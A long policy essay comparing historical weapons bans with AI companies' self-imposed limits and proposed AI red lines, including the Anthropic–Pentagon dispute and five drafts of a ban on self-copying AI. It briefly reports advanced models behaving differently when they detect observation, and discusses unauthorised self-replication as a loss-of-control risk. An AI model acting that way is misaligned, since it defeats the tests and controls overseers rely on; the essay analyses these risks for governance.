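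Then, on 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This shows that a company may act more cautiously than its written promises require. But the pause covers only general release, while the old commitment also covered training, and Anthropic can end the pause whenever it chooses.

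### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful purposes"

A limit in a contract is harder to change than one in a company policy, because the customer has to agree. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and later asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

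On 26 February 2026, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Later that day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons. He added that agencies can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. If Parnell's account was right, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who could forbid it. The government had a reasonable concern that officers would have to negotiate with a supplier over whether its software may support a particular operation.

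The talks failed at the end of February, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The judges in the majority also accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according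 to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This reasoning could affect other suppliers, because a company that keeps the technical means to enforce a limit on its product also keeps some influence over it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that he skipped a required notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it. The September ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic's victory in San Francisco does not lift the designation that the appeals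 court upheld, because the two decisions concern different laws.

### Whether "lawful use" leaves a limit

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and published part of the wording. The contract lets the military use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes, but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

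That clause adds little to existing rules. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in January 2023, does not ban them but requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review some weapons before development and use. A weapon that chose its own targets could pass that review and satisfy the contract. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon cannot loosen the limit by rewriting the directive. However, the directive already permits weapons that Anthropic wanted to exclude.

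The contract's limit on surveillance is stronger. The first version mostly required the Pentagon to follow existing law, which would have left purchased data available. After criticism, OpenAI announced an addition in March 2026 that bars the military from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that it buys. Buying such data can be legal, so the addition forbids something that a bare "lawful use" clause would allow. The word "intentionally" still leaves room for surveillance that the government describes as incidental to a foreign investigation, much as Protocol IV on lasers excuses incidental blinding. The addition also begins by referring to applicable laws, so the government could argue that it forbids only unlawful surveillance.

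A promise of lawful use limits the customer only where the contract adds something to the law or keeps the customer bound by a current rule even if the government later relaxes it. OpenAI kept some practical control, since it planned to run the models in the cloud with its own safety filters and to involve security-cleared employees. Those arrangements may restrain the military more than the contract's wording does. They also give OpenAI the kind of influence that the appeals court accepted as a security risk in Anthropic's case.

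### Telling learning from retreat

Companies have good reasons to revise their promises. Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were essentially chat programs, before they could browse the web or carry out long tasks. It originally tested models every three months but found that the deadline encouraged hurried work, so in 2024 it changed the interval to six months. If it could not have amended the policy, it would have had to keep a schedule it believed produced worse tests.

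Critics reply that a promise about future dangers is valuable mainly because it still applies when it becomes hard to keep. In August 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicted that a leading developer would change or ignore a threshold if its model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. He accepted that companies should sometimes relax their rules, but wanted a much stronger justification when a decision under those rules is pending. He also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had so far seemed to make good decisions about which models to release.

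The timing, direction and announcement of a change can help outsiders judge it.

| Change | Timing | Direction | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | During work with DARPA | Looser | Changelog described it as clearer wording |
| Google, February 2025 | No known product awaiting a decision | Looser | Blog post did not mention the deleted pledge |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Eight days before the safeguard first applied | Looser | Changelog gave the change and reasons |
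| Anthropic, February 2026 | Two weeks after it reported difficulty ruling out a threshold | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | Full explanation on the day it took effect |

The timing of a revision is suggestive but can mislead, because people often discover a rule's faults only when they have to apply it. A better test is whether the company cites evidence it lacked when it made the promise. Anthropic's inconclusive laboratory studies meet that test, but its argument about insiders does not. Whether limits are loosened or tightened means more over several revisions than in one, since a company that is simply learning should sometimes find that its limits were too loose.

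Outside review is the strongest sign that a company is keeping to its limits, if the reviewer can see the evidence and publish a disagreement. METR showed that this can work when its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. But the review gave METR no power to stop Anthropic from changing its policy. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, and the company does not have to publish them before the day they take effect.

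A company could make its promises more credible by waiting, say, 90 days before any loosening of them took effect. Under such a rule, Anthropic could not have used the new exclusion for insiders when it released Opus 4. It would have had to meet the old standard, delay the model or release it under the lower safety level. It could have chosen the lower level because it also decided whether the model had reached the threshold, so a waiting period would work best if someone outside the company reviewed that decision too.

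## How much of the difference wording explains

AI companies can rewrite their own limits, an option that most people who wanted to escape a ban in the other cases lacked. The table compares how each ban defined what it prohibited, how the ban weakened, and who could interpret or change it.

| Case | Kind of definition | Main route of erosion | Who interprets | How the text changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
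| Gas declaration, 1899 | Purpose of a projectile | Narrow reading, then open violation | Each government | New treaty | Collapsed in 1915 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | General-purpose criterion, plus lists | Violations that the accused government denies | Member states, through the OPCW | One vote against blocks an amendment; lists change more easily | Definition intact, some breaches |
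| Its law-enforcement exemption | Use test | Widened exemption | Same | Same | Narrowed for some aerosols in 2021, otherwise disputed |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Design test | Narrowing during drafting | Each government | Consensus | No well-documented use in war since |
| Landmines, 1997, and cluster munitions, 2008 | Design test, with numerical limits for cluster munitions | Withdrawal | Each government, and members' meetings | Two-thirds vote | Definitions intact, five states gone |
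| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Function, with a list of current hardware | Narrow reading | The two governments | Both must agree | Reinterpretation defeated; United States left in 2002 |
| EU ban on live facial recognition, 2024 | Use test | Narrow reading of "real time" | Commission guidance, regulators, courts | EU legislation | Disputed, apparently untested in court |
| American city bans | Use test | Actors who are not bound | City departments, courts | Usually a council vote | Police got results from outsiders |
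| AI chip controls, 2022 onwards | Numerical threshold | Redesign, then political loosening | Commerce Department | Agency rule | Tightened in 2023, loosened in 2026 |
| AI companies' own limits | Banned uses and capability thresholds | Open rewriting | The company | Company decision | Several loosened since 2024 |

All three use tests had problems, perhaps because each let someone lawfully keep the technology. Otherwise, the kind of definition doesn't predict the result well. Governments have apparently kept to the design test for lasers, but five have abandoned the one for landmines.

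How a ban is weakened depends more on who can change its text. AI companies and the Commerce Department rewrote their own rules. Nvidia could not rewrite the chip rule, so it redesigned its chips, and San Francisco's police officers asked other agencies to run searches for them. The Reagan administration needed Soviet consent to amend the ABM Treaty, but it could try to reinterpret the treaty on its own. Wording helps determine which of these methods are available, but it is less clear that it determines whether anyone wants to use them.

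### Value, visibility, stigma and reciprocity

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to restrain weapons since ancient times and grouped the causes of success into two categories. *Desirability* is a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and danger to the political order. *Feasibility* depends on whether governments can agree on a clear line, keep to it, check that others do, and bring in enough countries. Of these factors, wording mainly affects the clarity of the line.

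Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, gives wording even less weight. He lists six traits that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate, and all of them concern the weapon and how people react to it, not the text of the ban. He thinks effectiveness may matter most. For example, governments have restricted the use of incendiary weapons near civilians but still allow armies to use them against soldiers, because few other weapons work as well against troops in fortified positions.

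Two bans outside the table support him. A 1980 protocol bans weapons whose "primary effect" is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. That phrase leaves about as much room for argument as "primarily designed" in the 1996 mine protocol. But armies have little reason to exploit it, because a glass splinter makes a wound harder to treat without doing more to disable a soldier. When the medieval church banned the crossbow, everyone knew what a crossbow was, but the ban never worked because the weapon was too useful against mounted nobles.

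However, military value is hard to measure separately from the outcome. Watts argues that armies gave up gas partly because it had never offered them much. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which restrict sight and breathing and make soldiers shoot less accurately. They argue that far more states would use gas if military value were all that mattered. If we infer that a weapon was useless from the fact that governments gave it up, no case could disprove the claim that governments give up weapons because they are useless.

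Landmines provide a better test because the need for them changed while their definition stayed the same. Five of Russia's neighbours left the Ottawa Convention after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the unchanged definition cannot explain why. The Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS* treats the moves to withdraw as evidence that a weapon's usefulness can override humanitarian limits.

A ban may also hold because people can see violations. San Francisco's ordinance expressly forbade city police to obtain facial recognition results, but outsiders could not easily tell when an officer asked another agency for them. The ABM Treaty's wording was much more open to argument, but each side could photograph the other's radars and launchers from space. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban can work without formal inspections if rivals have some way to observe compliance. Wording still affects what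 they need to observe, since a ban on possession requires less evidence than a ban on one use.

Stigma is harder to separate from wording, because a flat rule can itself strengthen stigma. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that this is why the drafters of the landmine and cluster munition treaties wrote "never under any circumstances" and put the complicated exceptions in the definitions. But prohibitions on poison are far older than modern treaties, and Scharre and Lamberth think those early prohibitions helped the later bans on chemical and biological weapons succeed. In her Hoover Institution essay, Trabucco also credits the OPCW's monitoring with reinforcing the taboo on chemical weapons.

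Governments may also obey a ban because they expect their rivals to obey it, or fear what will happen if they break it first. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, although democratic institutions made some governments slower to respond in kind. Early in the Second World War, for instance, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. The rules did not change, but after German crews hit central London by mistake in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin and Hitler launched the Blitz.

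Fear of reprisals can produce restraint even without a written rule. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught with one. Reciprocity explains much less about bans within a single country, where a group such as San Francisco's police has no rival force to match its restraint.

### Clear lines and complicated definitions

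Scharre and Lamberth find that outright bans have generally worked better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. Their main examples of failure are rules on aircraft and submarines that broke down under the pressures of war. The Hague rules of 1907 forbade the bombing of "undefended" cities. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship.

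These failures are weaker evidence for clear wording than they first appear. A submarine captain could understand what the law required, and Germany tried to comply at first. But even a lightly armed merchant ship could threaten a surfaced submarine, so a captain who obeyed the law risked losing his vessel. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complete bans on submarines and military aircraft might have worked better. That seems doubtful for submarines, since Watts reports that repeated attempts to ban them failed.

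The mine and cluster munition treaties show that a treaty can ban a weapon outright and still define it in a complicated way. An army deciding whether to buy a cluster munition has time to check it against five conditions with lawyers and engineers, whereas a pilot deciding whether a city counts as undefended may have only minutes. Scharre and Lamberth similarly argue that complicated rules are easier to follow in peacetime. The American and Soviet missile treaties contained many such rules, but those treaties governed production and deployment, and only two countries had to agree to them.

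### Why the laser ban is a weak precedent

Human Rights Watch presented the ban on blinding lasers as a model for banning autonomous weapons. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that conditions for the laser ban were unusually favourable. Combining her own historical research with Watts's, she lists twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. A clear and narrow scope is only one of them. Others include that the weapon is ineffective, that there is another way to do the same job, that the weapon is publicly notorious, and that others can identify violations.

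Armies that gave up blinding lasers could still use lasers to aim weapons, dazzle people or kill them. Crootof calls the distinction between blinding and killing "morally bizarre", but it meant that armies gave up little by accepting the ban. She thought that only public campaigning clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also thought governments were unlikely to agree soon to a widely ratified treaty specifically about these weapons.

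The same favourable conditions make it hard to tell what effect the wording of the laser ban had. Sweden's broader text might have worked just as well, because few governments wanted weapons built to blind people. The effect of the wording would be easier to judge if a similar design test applied to a useful weapon.

The laser ban also depends on medical assumptions that could change. A critic in Just Security argues that bans on particular technologies can become obsolete, citing progress in treating blindness. Such progress could weaken the case for the ban. It could also narrow the ban, because the Protocol defines permanent blindness as irreversible and uncorrectable. If doctors learned to repair burned retinas, a weapon designed to burn them might become lawful without anyone amending or reinterpreting the text.

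### Three closer comparisons

Comparing the 1899 gas declaration with the Chemical Weapons Convention can't isolate the effect of wording, because the two bans differ in other ways. The Convention has a much broader definition, and governments have used gas far less since it took effect than they did in the First World War. But it also has inspectors, bans possession and followed decades of revulsion against gas. Even its broad definition did not stop the Syrian government from using gas. In Scharre and Lamberth's account, that government had no fear of retaliation in kind.

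A comparison within the First World War holds more factors constant, because the same armies used both gas cylinders, which the 1899 Hague declaration did not cover, and gas shells, which it did. The loophole may still have done harm by making later shell attacks easier to justify as reprisals for the cylinder attack at Ypres.

The gas declaration and the Convention show how a ban's wording can change an accused government's defence. Germany's lawyers disputed the law after the gas attack at Ypres, while Russia disputed the facts after the Salisbury poisoning. Inspectors and laboratories can help to settle a factual dispute.

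The 1996 mine protocol and the Ottawa Convention are much closer in time and concern the same weapon. Ottawa's drafters removed "primarily" from the definition, and its members later destroyed tens of millions of mines. Removing the word cannot explain that success, because ordinary anti-personnel mines met both definitions. The protocol mostly regulated how armies used mines, while Ottawa required members to give them up.

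The two treaties also attracted different governments. Those most willing to give up mines wrote and joined the stricter one, while the United States, China and Russia stayed outside it. Its tight definition may therefore reflect its members' commitment as well as cause their compliance. Removing "primarily" closed a legal gap, but the comparison can't show how many mines armies would have kept under the looser wording.

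The October 2023 revision of the American chip rule gives the clearest evidence that a definition changed behaviour. While the rule counted the speed of links between chips, Nvidia slowed the links and kept the full processing performance. Once the rule stopped counting link speed, Nvidia restored the fast links and cut processing performance instead. The government was trying to restrict the same company's sales to the same country throughout, so the change in design is hard to explain except by the wording of the rule.

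The chip comparison cannot show how much the new definition slowed Chinese AI development, because smuggling, rented chips and better training methods also affected it. It also cannot show that a better threshold would have lasted, since the Trump administration later chose to loosen the controls. Nvidia also had a financial reason to design chips right up to the limit, which many governments bound by weapons treaties do not have.

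All these comparisons involve very few cases. If each of Crootof's twelve conditions is either present or absent, they can combine in 4,096 ways, but the table has only ten rows. Watts concedes that politics, culture, timing and personalities may outweigh the traits he identified.

Another bias comes from choosing bans known for disputes over their wording, which makes wording look more important than it usually is. Ypres and the dispute over the ABM Treaty became famous partly because lawyers argued about the terms. The ban on undetectable fragments has attracted much less attention because hardly anyone wanted the weapon, and proposals that governments rejected never became bans, so a collection of bans omits them.

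### Exemptions as the price of agreement

Negotiators often accept an exemption because a government will not join without it, and this can be a good bargain. The Chemical Weapons Convention let governments keep tear gas for their police, and Russia and the United States, which had the largest declared chemical arsenals, both joined. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Nobody can prove that either would have refused to join without the exemption, but a treaty without them would have left most of the world's chemical weapons in place.

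*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* uses the 1996 mine protocol to argue for less strict rules that more countries would join. It assumes that the best approach is the one most likely to reduce human suffering, and on that basis regulation that the United States, China and Russia obey may be better than a ban they reject. Scharre and Lamberth quote Crootof, who likewise finds it hard to call a ban successful if the countries that make or use the weapon have not joined.

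The case against such bargains is that every member can use an exemption, including governments that never asked for it and those that come to power much later. Russia relied on the law-enforcement exemption after the Moscow theatre siege of 2002, and the other members took 19 years to adopt a decision against that kind of aerosol. An exemption also makes a ban less absolute, which may weaken the stigma that restrains countries outside it.

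Negotiators may also grant an exemption to win agreement they would have got without it. The United States secured an exception for lasers used against optical equipment, then cancelled the rifle-mounted laser that would have benefited most from it, so it might have accepted a stricter text. The other delegations could not have known this in Vienna, and a government that wants an exemption has good reason to exaggerate how much it needs one.

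An exemption is easier to defend when the government seeking it gives up something substantial in return, and when others can tell the exempt activity from the banned one. The tear-gas exemption met the first condition well but the second less well, since police and soldiers can use the same grenade. The 2011 proposal on cluster munitions would have required a large sacrifice from the United States, but it would also have allowed the unreliable M85.

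Putting a time limit on an exemption could reduce how much it weakens a ban. When the exemption expires, the ban becomes stricter unless the governments that want the exemption persuade the others to renew it. In 1899 governments put a five-year limit on the ban itself when they prohibited dropping explosives from balloons. France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the 1907 renewal, and it did little to restrain bombing in later wars.

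## Defining prohibited AI capabilities

Negotiators of earlier bans could usually point to the thing they wanted to prohibit, but proposed AI red lines often prohibit a capability, which is harder to define. Governments have already met this problem in a European ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and in a long dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon.

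### The proposals

In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety and the think tank The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the United Nations. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. They asked governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers did not endorse particular lines, but their examples included bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on AI systems that can replicate themselves without human authorisation. They hoped that by that deadline governments would at least start treaty negotiations or work on a General Assembly resolution.

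Governments have since called for oversight of AI without agreeing on any red line. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026). But President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework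 to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Governments now look almost certain to miss the campaign's deadline, and even if they develop the framework within a year, it will probably come long after that deadline.

The organisers did find some agreement on subjects. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London for a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* lists the seven domains they identified:

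- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
- loss of control over AI systems
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- offensive cyber capabilities
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

The experts agreed much less about wording and did not reach full consensus on the specific red lines they discussed. To prevent loss of control, for example, they considered banning models that update their own weights in real time and denying advanced models direct access to the hardware that runs them. An inspector could check compliance with these restrictions more easily than with a general rule against losing control.

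The most far-reaching proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines artificial superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". An inspector could not apply that definition to a half-trained model, so the main prohibitions set numerical limits. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility.

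The chip limit supports the training limits by slowing developers who hide below it. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations, enough for a training run that should be monitored, and about five years to perform 10^24, enough for a banned one.

Developers can also improve AI through better algorithms, without using more computation. The treaty would therefore ban research that advances towards superintelligence or endangers verification. That clause is much easier to dispute than a count of chips, because researchers may disagree about where a line of work is leading. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

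### Uses, behaviours, capabilities and development

These proposals combine four kinds of ban, which require different evidence.

| What the ban covers | Example of a breach | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A government lets an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons | What the government did |
| Behaviour | A system copies itself without permission | What the system did |
| Capability | A system is able to copy itself, even if it never has | Test results |
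| Development | A company trains a model with more than 10^24 operations | Records of chips and training |

The Global Call conflates bans on behaviour with bans on capability. It describes red lines on behaviours as concerning "what the AI systems can do", which is a capability. Its example on self-replication covers systems "capable of" replicating without authorisation, so a system could be illegal even if it had never tried to replicate. A ban on behaviour would not apply to that system until it acted. A ban on development would apply earliest, before anyone knew what the finished system could do.

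A system's *capability* is what it can do, while its *propensity* is what it tends to do. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a similar difference between governments' powers and their intentions. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. A promise might not be enough, because a country's present conduct may be a poor guide to how it would act with far more power, and its intentions may change with its leaders. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make threatening rivals' survival very difficult or impossible.

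Both reasons for doubt also apply to AI systems. A model that never copies itself in tests may behave differently after further training, or once it becomes more capable. Patell and Guest's options for AI systems include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that specifies how a model should behave, which would affect its propensity. Another option is to use hardware mechanisms to avoid certain capabilities. Banning a capability gives more assurance than relying on good behaviour, but it also forbids capable systems that would never have caused harm.

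### Why a capability is hard to define

A chemist with a good sample can usually tell whether it contains a nerve agent, but a dangerous AI capability is harder to isolate because it tends to come with general ability. An AI agent that can rent a server, install software and move large files for a customer has many of the skills it would need to copy itself. The general-purpose criterion separates harmless from harmful stocks of chlorine partly by quantity, but quantity doesn't help with a model because a single copy can serve either purpose.

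Testers also have to infer a capability from a system's performance. A system that succeeds evidently has the capability under those conditions, but one that fails may either lack it or have been given poor instructions. At the Athens Roundtable, participants pointed out that some advanced models have behaved differently when they detected that they were being observed. The M85 bomblet also did better in tests than in war, but only because the testers fired it onto hard ground.

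The result also depends on the tools the model can use. The same model might fail a task alone but succeed with internet access and more time. Drafters therefore have to decide whether a ban covers the model by itself, with its developer's tools, or with any tools a user might add. The first option would miss many dangerous systems, and the last would make developers responsible for software they have never seen.

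A capability can also exist before anyone measures it. Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, and in September an outside tester finds that it can copy itself. Under a flat ban on having such a model, the company has been breaking the law for six months without knowing it. If the ban applies only to companies that know about the capability, companies have a reason not to look for it. A duty to test would reduce that incentive, but testers can still disagree about the results, as METR and Anthropic found when they tried to judge whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's research threshold.

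### The European ban on sexual-image systems

The AI Act's newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, deals with some of these difficulties. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. Nobody may place such a system on the market, put it into service or use it.

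Consent has to be explicit, informed and specific to the material, so an actor who agreed to appear nude in a film has not agreed to an AI-generated scene. This clause does not cover pictures of invented people or obvious cartoons. Editing a picture counts as manipulation only if it exposes more of the person's intimate parts or changes the sexual activity shown. A separate clause bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent, but preserves some defences under national law.

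Both clauses set different tests for suppliers and users of AI systems. A supplier breaks the ban if making the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. That test alone would have been easy to avoid, because a company could market the software as a general photo editor. The law therefore also covers a system if the supplier has not installed adequate safeguards and the system's design, training or capabilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material.

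A supplier may therefore sell a general-purpose image generator that it knows could make sexual images of real people, provided that reasonable safeguards reliably prevent this and correct any misuse that the supplier observes or that others report. The wording resembles Sweden's proposal to ban the "expected result" of blinding people with lasers, with a defence for suppliers who take adequate precautions.

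The ban applies less clearly to a company that publishes only a model's weights. The ban covers AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as one component of a system, so the company could argue that the supplier is whoever builds an application around the model. If someone removes a safeguard from a published model, the company might also call this a significant technical modification, while a regulator might reply that a safeguard anyone can easily remove was never adequate.

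The phrase "reasonable and adequate" adds a standard to an otherwise categorical ban, so suppliers will be able to argue about what they should have done. But regulators and courts will decide those arguments, whereas an AI company interprets its own safety policy. A large supplier that loses can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Defining autonomous weapons

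Governments have spent more than a decade discussing weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Most of those talks have taken place under the 1980 convention that also contains the laser ban. In April 2018 China called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it had defined a few days earlier by five features:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or controls it at any point during its task.
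- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions or targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities.

Lawfare, a website on national security law, described China's definition as very narrow. A weapon would have to have all five features to be banned, but one with an off switch lacks the third, and one that attacks only tanks arguably lacks the fourth. The cluster munitions treaty also has five conditions, but a weapon must meet all of them to escape the ban. The American think tank CNAS pointed out that China's proposed ban covered only use, and that on the same day China's air force announced details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms (CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2018).

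China's working paper *CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.6* (2022) applies the same five features to what it calls "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It introduces the list with the words "but not limited to", which leaves room for more features. Adding them could narrow the ban further, because a weapon has to meet the listed conditions to be banned, and each new condition would let more weapons escape.

The convention's expert group chose a broader definition. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covered combinations of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records concerns that the word "identify" would narrow the definition. If a soldier identified several possible targets and the machine chose which to attack, the manufacturer could claim that the machine had not identified anything.

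In September 2026 the group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, said that the definition in its final wording depended on what a system could do, not on its design purpose or primary function, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but not adopted them. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the definition by describing a weapon as "primarily designed" for something else, a phrase that weakened the 1996 rules on landmines.

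The chairman also explained an exclusion for attacks on a "specific group of targets" chosen by military personnel, such as a particular column of tanks. A drone sent to find and destroy any tank in a valley still counts as an autonomous weapon, because the officer who sent it has chosen only a category of target.

A broad definition achieves little if the rules attached to it are weak. Russia, the United States and others insisted on removing references to design and development from the group's report, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The final text also dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Türkiye said for the record that it understood the definition to be only descriptive, and that a requirement for human control would still allow autonomous functions within limits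 a person had authorised beforehand. If those limits were wide, this reading could allow a weapon to operate alone for a long time.

In its August 2026 *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a stricter rule for autonomous weapons that attack people. It would ban those "designed or used" in such a way that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers them. The words "or used" would cover an army that used an anti-tank weapon against soldiers. The blinding-laser ban does not clearly cover comparable misuse.

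Governments considered the group's report at the convention's review conference in November. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported a majority in favour of binding rules, but any decision needed consensus. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

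On 21 November the member states agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The agreement does not commit them to a binding treaty, and they have not decided which autonomous weapons to ban.

### One ban in five versions

The Global Call's example of self-replication shows how an AI ban is affected by its definition. Suppose a legislature wants to prohibit AI systems from copying themselves without authorisation, meaning that a system causes a working copy of itself to run on a computer that the system's operator did not choose.

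"Authorisation" needs a definition too, because otherwise a company could give a system standing permission to copy itself without limit. The law could require a named person to give permission in advance, for a stated purpose, place, period and maximum number of copies. The AI Act already requires similar limits when a court approves a live facial recognition search.

The first version is a list definition:

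> No one may develop, supply or use an AI system named in the annex.

If a ban covers only the models listed in its annex, a developer could escape it by releasing a slightly different model under a new name. Governments needed more than two years to add Novichok agents to the chemical schedules, and AI developers would probably release many new models in that time. Drafters can fix this by putting a general prohibition in the main text and stating that the annex does not define it. The annex could then identify systems that need inspection, and any version derived from a listed system could also count as listed until a regulator removed it.

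A design test would look more general:

> No one may develop, supply or use an AI system specifically designed to copy itself without authorisation.

If a ban covered only AI systems designed to copy themselves, a developer could say that it had designed its system to maintain software and had never intended it to copy itself. This would often be true, since training can produce abilities that nobody planned. The laser ban covers weapons with several functions by including the words "as one of their combat functions", but similar wording would not cover an ability nobody had designed. A better definition would also include systems that the developer "knows, or could discover by reasonable testing, are able to copy themselves without authorisation", so that a developer would gain nothing by refusing to test.

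An effect test avoids questions about the designer's purpose:

> No one may operate an AI system that copies itself without authorisation.

Operators would probably evade a ban on AI systems copying themselves by relabelling the copy, perhaps as a backup, an update or a different model, especially if it was not identical to the original. To prevent this, the law could define a copy as "any working system that reproduces a substantial part of the original's abilities, in whatever form and under whatever name". It would also have to deal with disputes over responsibility, which have been common in cases involving chemical weapons. It could require operators to keep records of what their systems do, and hold them responsible for unauthorised copying unless they could show that someone else had caused it. The ban would also need to cover attempts, because otherwise it would apply only after a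 system had copied itself.

A numerical threshold could apply before release:

> No one may supply an AI system that succeeds in more than 5 per cent of attempts at the standard self-copying test.

A developer could release a system that scored just below 5 per cent, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to score just below the chip limit. With a 5 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, a system would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A small test would also pass some systems that exceed the limit. If testers allowed one success in 20 attempts, a system with a true success rate of 10 per cent would pass about 39 per cent of the time.

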